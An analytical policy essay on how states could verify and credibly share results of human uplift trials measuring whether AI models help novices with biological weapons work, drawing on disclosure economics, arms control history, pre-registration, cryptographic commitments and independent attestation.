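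Meta's April 2025 card for Llama 4 is far less informative. It mentions testing whether the model would help attackers with chemical and biological weapons, but gives no numbers and doesn't report how many people took part, what they were compared with or how they did. Meta also let anyone download Llama 4, so it could not withdraw the model if the tests had missed something.

### What government institutes publish

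Government testers have less commercial reason to keep secrets, and their guidance leans towards openness. Canada's AI safety institute wrote *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a 2026 paper from the country's innovation and industry department (ISED), for an international network of such institutes. It asks evaluators to be as transparent as possible by default and to decide deliberately what to hold back, whereas the Frontier Model Forum releases information only when it is confident that doing so is safe.

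At a minimum, ISED wants evaluators to publish the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and its settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. Almost every result should also come with a confidence interval. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its score on similar questions could plausibly be from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

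The guidance names three types of material to withhold: data with dangerous content, adversarial methods that would help an attacker, and test questions that developers might train their next models on. For dangerous data, ISED suggests that evaluators describe how they built and checked the dataset and perhaps publish invented examples. A government could report an uplift trial in much the same way, explaining how it recruited and trained participants, kept the comparison group away from AI and graded the work, without releasing any transcripts.

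Governments have not always published detailed results. The UK AI Security Institute stated that novices with an AI model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but the statement did not include a success rate or a margin of error, even though these figures would not teach an attacker any biology.

ISED would allow evaluators to share more with trusted parties such as governments, networks of evaluators and independent oversight bodies. For the most dangerous data, it wants recipients to be carefully vetted and to have a legitimate need to know. A rival state bound by a halt trigger would obviously need to know, but the guidance leaves open whether such a state could pass the vetting.

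## Why would a rival state doubt a result it cannot inspect?

Suppose the reporting state announces that a new model gives dangerous uplift. It publishes a risk ratio but keeps the tasks, transcripts and individual results secret. Officials in the rival state could doubt the announcement because they suspect that the reporting state is lying, has made an honest mistake, or ran the trial partly to help its own weapons programme.

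### Lies, mistakes and hidden weapons work

A state could lie about a real trial by leaving out participants who spoiled the result, or by attributing the result to a different model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that much of the difficulty in checking compliance with AI rules is identifying which models, data and code a developer really used.

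Honest mistakes are harder to rule out than lies, because the people who make them believe what they report. A small trial can produce an impressive ratio by chance, graders can be too lenient, and a stand-in task can be much easier than the work it represents. Baker and colleagues point out that even a reliable test may not measure the danger that worries governments. So even a rival that fully trusted the reporting state's honesty would want to see its methods.

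A rival may suspect weapons work even if the announced result is true. A team that measures how much a model helps beginners with weapons-related steps also learns which steps the model makes easier. The rival might believe the risk ratio and conclude that the other side now has a useful tool for making weapons. It could then speed up its own work instead of stopping.

### The motive to lie runs both ways

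A halt to training favors whoever is ahead, because it leaves competitors roughly where they stand. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Chinese officials would have reason to be suspicious of an American announcement that came just as their own developers were catching up.

The trailing state could also have a motive to exaggerate. If it expected the gap to widen, a halt would limit its losses, and it might hope to keep training in secret while the leader obeyed. Whichever state exaggerates, the halt would bind it too, so it benefits from the lie only if it plans to cheat or expects its rival to lose more.

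Governments also have a simpler reason to deny danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the benefits of more capable AI go mainly to its developers, while everyone shares the catastrophic risks. A government that found dangerous uplift and admitted it would lose the benefits of further training but avoid only its own share of the harm. Baker and colleagues saw a milder version of this in 2025, when American and Chinese lawmakers both seemed to be backing away from ambitious AI rules for fear of falling behind.

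To account for these motives, the rival has to ask what the reporting state stands to gain, rather than always discounting bad news or always discounting good news. An alarming result is more believable from a state that would lose heavily from a halt. Such a report resembles the costly signals between AI rivals that *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and is free to lie. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The paper shows that the sender ends up reporting only a rough category, such as "high" or "low", and that the message can be more informative when the two sides want similar things.

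A rival state would doubt the result because the reporting state may gain by misstating it. In a standard example, the true danger of a model is a number *d*, equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The rival wants to choose a level of restriction equal to *d*, but the reporting state wants it to choose *d* + *b*, where *b* measures how far their interests differ. If *b* is 0.1, a state that found a danger of 0.5 would report 0.6 to get the restriction it wants. The rival would learn to correct for this, so exact reports can't last.

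Two rough categories can survive. Let *x* be the boundary between "low" and "high". The rival responds to each message with the middle of its range, which is *x*/2 for "low" and (1 + *x*)/2 for "high". A reporting state exactly at the boundary must be indifferent between the two messages, so its preferred restriction, *x* + *b*, must lie halfway between the two responses:

*x* + *b* = (1 + 2*x*) ÷ 4, which gives *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

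When *b* is 0.1, the boundary is 0.3. The state says "low" below that point and "high" above it, and has no reason to lie. When *b* is 0.02, the state can use up to five categories. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the boundary falls to zero and the rival can learn nothing from any message.

*Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, explains that a sender can reveal everything if the two sides want the same thing, but that talk is useless if one side's gain is always the other's loss. Rival states are between these extremes, since neither wants an epidemic but each wants to be ahead in AI. A halt trigger needs only a yes or a no, so rough categories would be good enough. But the rival should ignore an announcement of danger if it thinks the reporting state would make one whatever the trial found.

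### What a rival can infer from missing records

The reporting state could also show its records, which are harder to fake than a statement. Another branch of economics studies senders who can hide evidence but can't falsify it. Its central argument is that when a sender withholds evidence, others infer that the evidence is unfavorable.

In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom imagined a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but may not misstate them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman leaves out is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman (1981) with essentially the same argument.

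Suppose the strength of a state's evidence for its claim about a trial is scored at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, with each score equally likely, and the state can show its record or keep it secret. At first the rival might assume that a secret record has the average score of 50. A state with a score of 75 or 100 would then gain by showing its record. That would leave only scores of 0, 25 and 50 secret, so the rival would lower its estimate to their average of 25, and a state with a score of 50 would disclose too. The average would then fall to 12.5, so a state with a score of 25 would also disclose. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a state with no evidence stays silent.

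In general, a state discloses its evidence if it is at least as strong as the average the rival assumes when it sees nothing. Only states with weaker evidence then stay silent, so the rival lowers its assumption, and this repeats until it assumes the weakest evidence possible. If this process, called unravelling, applied to uplift trials, the rival could treat every secret record as worthless.

But the argument holds only if disclosure has no downside for the state and the rival knows that the state has something to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet about information that would move their company's share price but not its future earnings. One answer is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that a common theme of later models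 is that unravelling fails when senders can't prove that they lack evidence.

An information hazard is another innocent explanation for silence. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) covers both situations with one model, in which disclosure has a cost *c* that only the sender knows. The sender discloses if *x* − *c* is at least *S*. If the cost is always either zero or infinite, the model becomes Dye's. A trial record that is too dangerous to release under any circumstances has an infinite disclosure cost.

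If half of all records, whatever their strength, are too dangerous to release, states with releasable records scoring 50 or more will still show them. States with releasable records scoring 0 or 25 will withhold them, and the rival cannot tell these states from those that have no choice. The average strength of a secret record is then about 39. The rival should be slightly suspicious of secrecy, but it can no longer assume that a secret record is weak.

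The problem gets worse if the strongest evidence is also the most dangerous to release, as it may well be for a claim of high uplift. Suppose that records scoring 75 or 100 can never be released and all the others can. States with scores of 0 or 25 will also stay silent, so the average score of a secret record is 50. That was the rival's initial estimate, so silence doesn't change it. A state that invented its trial could claim that its records are too dangerous to release, just as a state with overwhelming evidence could.

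The excuse that secrecy keeps useful information from attackers is less convincing when the reporting state claims that its model is safe, because a record of failure is less useful to an attacker. A rival should therefore be more suspicious of a secret reassuring result than of a secret alarming one. It should also be suspicious if the state withholds harmless facts, such as the number of participants. Disclosing those facts would do almost no harm, so Milgrom's reasoning that withheld information is probably unfavorable applies to them almost fully.

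Bertomeu and colleagues also show that full disclosure can occur even when disclosing does the sender some harm. If the worst possible truth is bad enough, a sender can be harmed more by others believing it than by disclosing. A rival might exploit this by treating every refusal to disclose as proof of bad faith. But in uplift trials, that would push honest states to release material that could help someone build a weapon.

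### How far should an announcement change the rival's mind?

The rival can combine all these doubts into a single number, the false announcement rate. This is the chance that the reporting state would announce danger if the model were in fact safe. Suppose the rival starts out 30% sure that the model is dangerous, and thinks the reporting state would announce a truly dangerous model 90% of the time. If *f* is the false announcement rate, Bayes' rule gives the rival's belief after an announcement:

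(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × *f*).

Of 1,000 such models, 300 would be dangerous and 700 safe. The state would announce 270 of the dangerous models, and the number of safe models it also announced would depend on *f*.

| False announcement rate | Dangerous models announced | Safe models announced | Rival's belief after an announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 270 | 35 | 89% |
| 50% | 270 | 350 | 44% |
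| 90% | 270 | 630 | 30% |

Suppose a state announces that its model is safe. How much a rival learns from this depends on how likely the state would be to say the same thing if the model were dangerous. If that chance is 5%, the announcement leaves the rival almost sure that the model is safe. If it is 50%, the rival still thinks the model is probably safe. If it is 90%, the state would make the announcement equally often whether the model was dangerous or safe, so the rival's belief doesn't change.

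Every remedy for secrecy works by lowering the false announcement rate that the rival assumes. The true rate has no direct effect, so a scrupulous state with excellent methods gains nothing from its honesty if the rival still assumes 50%. A rival that would halt only when it was at least 80% sure would have to assume a rate just below 10%. A government that feared an epidemic far more than falling behind would accept a higher rate.

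Errors and lies both raise this rate. If an honest trial would wrongly flag a safe model 5% of the time, and the state would lie about 10% of the models its trial had cleared, the rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5%. The possibility of lying thus lowers the rival's belief after an announcement from 89% to 73%. A remedy that stopped only the lying could raise it back to 89% at most.

Unreported trials can raise the false alarm rate even if no one falsifies a result. If a state ran ten independent trials on a safe model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one. Even if ten trials were certain to catch a dangerous model, an announcement based on the most alarming result would leave the rival only about 52% sure that the model was dangerous. Similarly, in a version of Milgrom's model where the buyer can absorb only a few facts, the salesman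 reports the most favourable ones. A rival therefore needs to know how many trials the state ran as well as the result it announced.

The reporting state can also slant the result through its choice of test. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* describes a prosecutor facing a judge who thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty and who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses the investigation but never lies, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works. The prosecutor's best strategy is to choose one that always incriminates the guilty but also incriminates three-sevenths of the innocent. An incriminating report then raises the judge's estimate of the chance of guilt to 50%, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants although only 30% are guilty.

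A state that wanted a halt could make the danger look more likely by choosing an easy stand-in task or a low pass mark. If the rival would halt whenever it thought the danger was at least 50% likely, such a test could make it halt twice as often as the danger existed. A rival that couldn't see the task or the pass mark wouldn't know how much to discount the result.

How much a rival should believe a claim that a model is safe depends on how often the state would say the same of a dangerous model. Suppose the rival initially sees a 30% chance that the model is dangerous, and the state would declare 95% of safe models safe. If the state would also declare 10% of dangerous models safe, its claim lowers the rival's estimate to about 4%. If it would declare 60% of them safe, the estimate falls only to about 21%.

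This calculation doesn't account for the rival's suspicion that the reporting state is hiding weapons work. Better evidence of uplift would make the rival more confident that the model is dangerous, but it wouldn't show what else the reporting state was doing in its laboratories.

### Why arms control is rare

Arms control negotiators have long faced a similar problem, because the evidence that would reassure one state can endanger another. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Arms races are so expensive that both sides should usually prefer an agreement, and a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. But inspectors who can see whether a base holds banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

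Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but little enough that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. If the first requirement demands more openness than the second allows, no agreement is possible. If spies and satellites alone reveal enough to make cheating too risky, the states don't need inspections.

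Warships were easy to limit between the world wars because spies could see a battleship under construction. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain resisted partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower access, using a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

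A government can badly misread secrecy, as the United States did with Iraq. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspections of presidential palaces and of the Special Security Office. That office had hidden weapons programmes, and it also protected Saddam Hussein. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, senior American officials took his refusal as evidence that he was hiding weapons. They were reasoning like Milgrom's buyer, but Saddam was refusing in order to protect himself. The mistake was easier to make because Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War.

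The theory carries over only partly to uplift trials. In an arms inspection, a leaked secret hurts the monitored state and helps its opponent. A transcript that taught a terrorist group to make a dangerous virus would threaten both countries, so the rival would also want to keep it secret. The maximum in Coe and Vaynman's model exists because the monitoring state is tempted to exploit what it learns, and a shared danger creates no such temptation. The rival also needs to check only a finished experiment, whereas arms inspectors have to keep looking for cheating for as long as the agreement lasts.

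But trial records also contain trade secrets and model weaknesses that would help a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives tests of chemical and biological capabilities as an example of safety work that could leak sensitive national security information to the other side. If the rival had a covert biological weapons programme, the biological information in the records would help it too.

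The reporting state would also have to trust the rival's security, not only its intentions, since a rival that meant to keep the secret could still leak as much through carelessness as an enemy would. A state can often repair a weak point at a military base after revealing it, but nobody can recall a method for making a pathogen once the method has spread. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off therefore describes the AI secrets in a trial record well, but for the biology, the main risk is a leak to a third party.

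Solving the verification problem wouldn't be enough to produce an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the details of enforcement matter only once both adversaries are seriously open to a deal.

### The secret American biodefence projects

Governments have already had to explain secret research that imitated an attacker. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), published in the New York Times on 4 September 2001, revealed three American projects and reported that they mimicked the main steps a state or terrorist would take to build a biological arsenal. An uplift trial can have a similar purpose, although its participants usually work on stand-in tasks.

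In a project called Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet-designed germ bomb that lacked a fuse and other parts a working bomb needs. Pentagon experts built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from commercially available materials to show how easily a terrorist could do it. Both projects used harmless substitutes for germs. The Pentagon also planned to create a strain of anthrax like one that Russian scientists had engineered, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

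The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but allows defensive research, and the US government insisted that all three projects complied. A State Department official had argued, after the bomb tests ended in 2000, that the treaty forbade building even a partial model of a germ bomb for any reason. Other officials told Miller and colleagues that the United States would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had run the same projects.

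Foreign governments said little in public, but a European official quoted in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) said many Europeans were concerned and that the projects would make it "much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate defence. The official expected Western governments to raise the matter privately. The attacks of 11 September, a week after the revelations, may have softened the response. The episode is better evidence of suspicion among allies than of a diplomatic crisis, and a rival would probably be less willing than allies were to accept an innocent explanation.

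A rival would also remember that the Soviet Union and Iraq both falsely described large weapons programmes as defensive. Miller and colleagues note that the full extent of these programmes became known only in the 1990s, after officials from both countries defected. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, thought the secret American research "foolish, but not illegal". He argued that such experiments should be open to scientists and the public, because openness is evidence of good intentions. Such openness is difficult when the results would help an attacker.

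### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention can't settle such suspicions because it has no inspection system and doesn't define defensive research. Two governments could run the same experiment, one to test a vaccine and the other to prepare a weapon.

Negotiators had drafted an agreement to fill part of this gap by requiring countries to declare where they did certain kinds of defensive research and to open those sites to international inspection. The United States rejected the draft a few weeks before the newspaper's revelations. Officials told Miller and colleagues that a significant reason was the need to keep the projects secret, and that opponents of the draft feared it would show adversaries where the United States was vulnerable. Brugger reports that Victoria Clarke, the Pentagon's spokeswoman, denied that the rejection was connected with the projects and said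 the draft would have made biodefence very hard. If the officials were right, the United States faced the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspections that could have reassured other countries would also have exposed its weaknesses.

On 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a meeting of Biological Weapons Convention members in Geneva that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). A working group is due to make recommendations on seven subjects, including compliance and verification, to a review conference in 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that after its August session the group had only five negotiating days left to finish its report. Members had made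 progress on a proposed system for reviewing new science and technology, but were still deeply divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and expertise.

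## What can a published summary prove?

Summary disclosure is the easiest way to address a rival's doubts because it needs no inspectors or treaty. The reporting state publishes a trial's conclusions and main figures and withholds the rest of the record. A good summary lets the rival judge whether the experiment would support the conclusion if it happened as described. It can't prove that the experiment happened that way, because the reporting state is the only source for the account.

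### What the numbers tell a reader

Uplift studies vary a lot in what they report. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift since 2023. For a 2024 OpenAI study, it lists 100 participants, half of them experts and half students, and several named statistical tests. For a 2025 laboratory trial by Anthropic, it lists eight participants, no reported statistical methods and a finding of no evidence of uplift. If the eight were split into two equal groups, the result could have been statistically significant only if everyone with the model succeeded and everyone without it failed.

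Readers can learn almost nothing from a risk ratio alone. If two of 40 people succeed with a model and one of 40 without it, the risk ratio is 2, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 21. If 20 and 10 people succeed instead, the ratio is still 2, but the interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.7. When a state publishes its success counts and group sizes, readers can calculate the interval themselves. Readers can also use the counts to catch some mistakes, though not a careful lie, because a liar can make the figures consistent. In a group of 77 people, for example, four successes make 5.2% and five make 6.5%, so a reported rate of 6.0% must be wrong.

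The model version matters because a trial may have tested more than one model. Active Site's participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Because the set of models changed during the trial, nobody can attribute the result to any one of them. This is a minor problem for a scientific paper about AI in mid-2025, but it would be a serious one for a halt trigger that applied to a named model.

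### A weak model or a weak test?

A summary is least informative when it reports that people with the model did no better than people without it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that readers often can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model, weak elicitation or safeguards that the testers didn't try hard enough to get past. A trial with human participants can also fail in other ways, and publishing a few harmless figures would reveal most of these failures.

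| Why a capable model might show no effect | What the summary should give | Active Site's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people took part | Group sizes and the chance of detecting a real effect | 77 and 76 people; 36% for a doubling of the odds of success, 73% for a tripling |
| The task was too hard for everyone | Success rate without the model | 6.6% |
| The comparison group used AI anyway | Monitoring results and admissions | 4 of 76 admitted occasional use |
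| Participants barely used the model | Amount and type of use | 23 prompts a day on average; 40% never uploaded an image |
| Safeguards blocked useful answers | Which safeguards were on | Safety classifiers off |
| People gave up | Attendance | 128 of 153 attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions |

If a summary omits one of these figures, readers can't rule out the corresponding explanation. In Active Site's case, the figures suggest that the main problem was that the tasks were difficult. Light use of the models is a less convincing explanation, because Hong and colleagues found that the heaviest users were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

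When the result is alarming, the rival should instead look for unfair advantages given to the group that used the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that if only that group gets lessons in using AI, the lessons may also teach it some biology, which would exaggerate the model's effect. Active Site avoided this by training everyone before assigning them to groups. One line in the summary stating who received which training would let a reader rule this problem out.

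To support a safety claim, the state should name in advance the largest uplift it considers tolerable, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. The interval for Active Site's main result reaches 2.62, so it would pass if the limit were a ratio of 3 and fail if it were 2.

### Fixing the plan before the results

A state could still run an honest trial and then choose the analysis that suits it best. Pre-registration makes this harder. Researchers deposit a dated plan with an outside registry before the trial begins, and readers can later compare the plan with the report.

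Active Site registered its trial with AsPredicted, a public registry, before participants started work. The plan named completion of the core sequence as the main outcome, so the team could not later switch to cell culture, where the models looked more helpful. The team registered a detailed analysis plan separately, after the trial had started but before the analysts learned which participants had access to the models.

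The team made several changes to its original plan. On the second day it added an easier pass mark for measuring liquids, because participants had to pass to move on and few were meeting the original mark. It later cut the quantity of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure, because participants had received only small volumes of the necessary DNA. It also replaced its planned statistical test with one better suited to small counts. These changes look reasonable, and readers can judge them because the original plan is on record. But readers still have to trust the team's statement that it made the changes before it knew which participants had the models.

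Random assignment needs similar protection. A dishonest team could keep redrawing the groups by computer until it got a split it liked, and its summary could still truthfully describe the assignment as random. With 153 participants, about half of them biology students, the most lopsided of 1,000 draws would typically put about 49 of the biology students in the model group and 28 in the other.

Active Site prevented this by using the Randomness Beacon of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes a new random number every minute. The team registered in advance which times it would take numbers from. An independent statistician then fed those numbers into a program that produced the groups, and the team has published the program. Because the times were fixed before anyone could know the numbers, nobody could pick a favourable draw.

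NIST is a US government agency, so Chinese officials might suspect that an American team could learn or choose the beacon's numbers. The two states could instead each contribute a secret number and compute the starting point from both. Both states would have to lock in their numbers before either revealed one, or the state that revealed last could pick a number that suited it.

Registration also makes it harder to suppress a trial's results, because readers know to expect them, but somebody may still be able to stop publication. An advisory board authorised the release of Active Site's results. It included experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, and one representative from each of two funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's members include the companies whose models the trial tested. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on parts of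 the design but had no authority over it.

Letting a board decide what to release is sensible for a private study, but publishing a mild result can't show a sceptic that the board would have released an alarming one. Under a halt trigger, the states could agree beforehand to publish the success counts whatever they are, and let a board decide only which details to release.

### Committing to a secret record

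A detailed public plan for a dangerous trial could itself help an attacker. A cryptographic commitment gets around this by letting a state fix the contents of a file without showing it to anyone. It works like this:

1. The state puts the trial record in a file and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one letter of one transcript would produce a completely different hash.
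3. It publishes the hash and keeps the file secret.
4. Later, it shows the file to an agreed reader, such as a scientist whom both states accept.
5. The reader runs the same hash function on the file. If the result matches the published hash, the file is unchanged.

This works because nobody has a practical way to reconstruct a file from its hash or to make two different files with the same hash. The random number stops people from guessing the contents of short or predictable files. Without it, if a file contained only the two success counts from a trial of Active Site's size, anyone could hash all 6,006 possibilities in a moment and see which one matched.

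A state may want to open only part of the record. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes a way to do this for North Korea's nuclear sites. The United States wanted a complete list at the start of negotiations, but North Korea had reason to fear that the list would be used to choose targets. Under the proposal, North Korea would commit to the whole list immediately and reveal one site at a time as talks progressed.

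The same method would suit a trial record. Let *P*, *O*, *T* and *S* be the hashes of the protocol, the individual outcomes, the transcripts and the model settings, each with its own random number. The state publishes only

top hash = hash(hash(*P*, *O*), hash(*T*, *S*)).

To reveal only the outcomes and keep the transcripts secret, it gives the reader the outcomes with their random number, the hash *P*, and the combined hash of *T* and *S*. The reader calculates *O* from the outcomes and their random number, then calculates the top hash and compares it with the published one.

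The state could also give each participant a separate entry and let the rival choose which to open. If the state had faked 31 of 153 entries, ten random picks would include at least one fake about 90% of the time. The rival would still have to recognise the fake, perhaps by interviewing the participant.

Rivals may not trust each other's cryptography. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining two hash functions, one chosen by each side, so that the commitment stays secure as long as at least one of them is sound.

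A state can do any of this without a treaty. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes a hypothetical state that limits its own missiles without a treaty partner. The state would publish a protected declaration, use a public random number generator to select silos, and let satellites observe that they were empty. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose using commitments to track individual warheads, with added proofs that a state is obeying a treaty without revealing the data.

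AI developers already use commitments. By April 2026, Anthropic had used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious software flaws. More than 99% of all the flaws it had found were still unfixed, so Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published hashes of some of the reports and working attacks in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

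### What a commitment leaves open

Carlini and colleagues admit in a footnote that a hash proves nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty". A state could invent 153 participants, write their transcripts with an AI model and publish a hash of the files, and the hash would still match when a reader later checked them.

A state that published a new hash after each of 39 laboratory sessions would find it harder to lie, because it couldn't wait for the final result and then rewrite the early notebooks. It would have to plan the fraud from the start, which a government could do if it had decided on its answer before the trial began.

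A commitment also can't show that the state ran only one trial. The state could commit to an alarming record and a reassuring one, then open whichever suited it. The rival could insist that the state number all its commitments and eventually open every one, but the state could still hide a trial by never publishing a hash for it.

The North Korean proposal partly addresses the problem of omissions. It divides the country into 151,200 points on a map and requires an entry for each, even if only to record that nothing is there. If American intelligence later spotted a suspicious building, North Korea would have to reveal the entry for that point. A site missing from the list would prompt a special inspection.

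States could copy this with a register that had an entry for every advanced model in every quarter, marked "no trial" if none took place. Philippe and colleagues also describe linking each period's signed commitment to the previous one, so that a state can't later disown or replace part of its history. If a defector or a leaked document then revealed an unlisted trial, the rival could prove that the state had lied. But the register would do little to help anyone discover an unlisted trial in the first place. Satellites can see a missile site, whereas an uplift trial needs only an ordinary laboratory and some volunteers.

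### Releasing the record later

Some secrets become safe to publish later. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that testers could share a model's specific weaknesses more widely once the developer has fixed them, or after a set time such as 12 months. With a commitment in place, readers could then check that nobody had edited the record. The prospect of exposure might also discourage a state from lying.

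Delaying publication works well for software flaws, because a fix makes the old report mostly harmless. A developer can likewise repair a gap in a model's safeguards if it still controls the model. But nobody can issue a fix for a method of making a virus, so the most dangerous transcripts might never become safe to release.

A halt decision also can't wait that long. If American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, a 12-month delay is longer than the lead. China would have to stop training on trust and learn a year later whether the evidence was sound. If it kept training until the record was published, it would halt a year after the danger was discovered. Even ordinary publication is slow. Active Site finished its laboratory work on 22 August 2025, but the paper is dated 18 February 2026, and developers had released newer models by then.

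One compromise would be a provisional halt that began when the state published its summary and lapsed unless the state opened the record to an agreed reader within, say, 60 days. That would limit the harm from a false alarm, but it depends on finding a reader both sides trust.

### Doubts that full access would not remove

Even a rival that read a trial's full report might not know what to conclude. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running randomised trials or similar studies of AI uplift. Two of the paper's authors also worked on the Active Site trial. The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them on biology, and the researchers expected three never to be made public for commercial or security reasons. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the findings may miss problems that arise inside those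 companies.

Some of the complaints were about poor reporting, which a better summary would fix. One interviewee said that system cards often don't make clear what testers did: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" Others concerned the experiments themselves. Interviewees worried about comparison groups secretly using AI, and about beginners who might do much better after months of practice with it. They also raised less obvious problems:

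- **Silent changes to the model.** A developer can update a model or its safeguards during a trial without telling the testers. One interviewee, while planning a cybersecurity study, noticed that what was supposedly the same model had begun refusing more requests. The earlier version was no longer available.
- **Untested routes.** Researchers have to restrict participants to a few ways of doing a task. Finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others.
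- **The wrong people.** Nobody can recruit real terrorists, so testers use students or professionals, whose motives and persistence may be very different.
- **Expectations.** Participants know whether they have AI, and that knowledge may change how hard they try.

Most of these problems undermine claims of safety more than claims of danger. Untested routes, inexperienced users and cheating in the comparison group all tend to make uplift look smaller than it is. Expectations may instead exaggerate uplift, since people who believe AI will help them may work harder. Silent updates to the model could push a result either way, and they wouldn't appear in the trial record if the testers never knew about them. Interviewees wanted developers to guarantee a fixed version of the model for the length of a study.

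Paskov and colleagues conclude that governments should base decisions on several studies with different designs. A halt trigger would need a single "go/no-go" answer from uplift studies, but *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that regulators don't currently need one.

The states could require two independent trials to flag a model as dangerous before a halt began. If each trial had a 5% chance of flagging a safe model and an 80% chance of flagging a dangerous one, requiring both would cut the false alarm rate to 0.25%, but only 64% of dangerous models would be flagged twice. The second trial would also take time, during which the developer might replace the model.

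## Can an independent reviewer vouch for a secret result?

A cryptographic commitment only helps if somebody opens the file, and an agreed independent reviewer could open it years before the contents were safe to publish. The reviewer could then issue an attestation, a signed statement confirming that it has seen the withheld material and giving its conclusions. The rival would be relying on the reviewer's word instead of the reporting state's, which is an improvement only if the reviewer was able to discover a lie and free to report it.

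### What an attestation has to say

*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends attestation when a developer thinks a detail is too sensitive to publish. The developer leaves the detail out of its public report, gives it to an independent third party such as a national AI safety institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. The developer has to confirm that it shared the specific information it left out, and the statement has to be about that information, not just a general remark that outsiders had looked at the model.

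One of the standard's invented examples, a test question and sample answer about enhancing a pathogen, shows how much a developer could black out. It leaves out the names of the pathogen and the gene, along with about 1,000 words of laboratory and safety procedures. A reader can see how long and technical a good answer has to be, but only someone with the full text can judge whether the answer would work.

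The value of an attestation depends on what the reviewer did before signing it. In a trial like Active Site's, a reviewer who only received the files could confirm only that they exist. A reviewer who recalculated the risk ratio from each participant's result could find mistakes in the analysis, and one who retested stored samples could find invented successes. But only someone who had been in the laboratory could say whether the participants were beginners working without help. The statement should therefore describe what the reviewer did as well as what they concluded. A rival would learn far more from "We picked 15 participants at random, retested their samples and interviewed them" than from "we reviewed the trial and agree with its conclusions".

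### Outside testers in biology

SecureBio, the nonprofit that tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, comes closest to doing this work in biology. It follows AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators that it helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. The standard covers access to the model, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods, and protection of sensitive information.

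SecureBio has published its rules for applying the standard. It asks developers for a version of the model without safety filters or safety training and one close to the public release, and it reports which versions it received. If the access was too limited to judge something, it says so. Developers see SecureBio's public report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a result because it makes them look bad. SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

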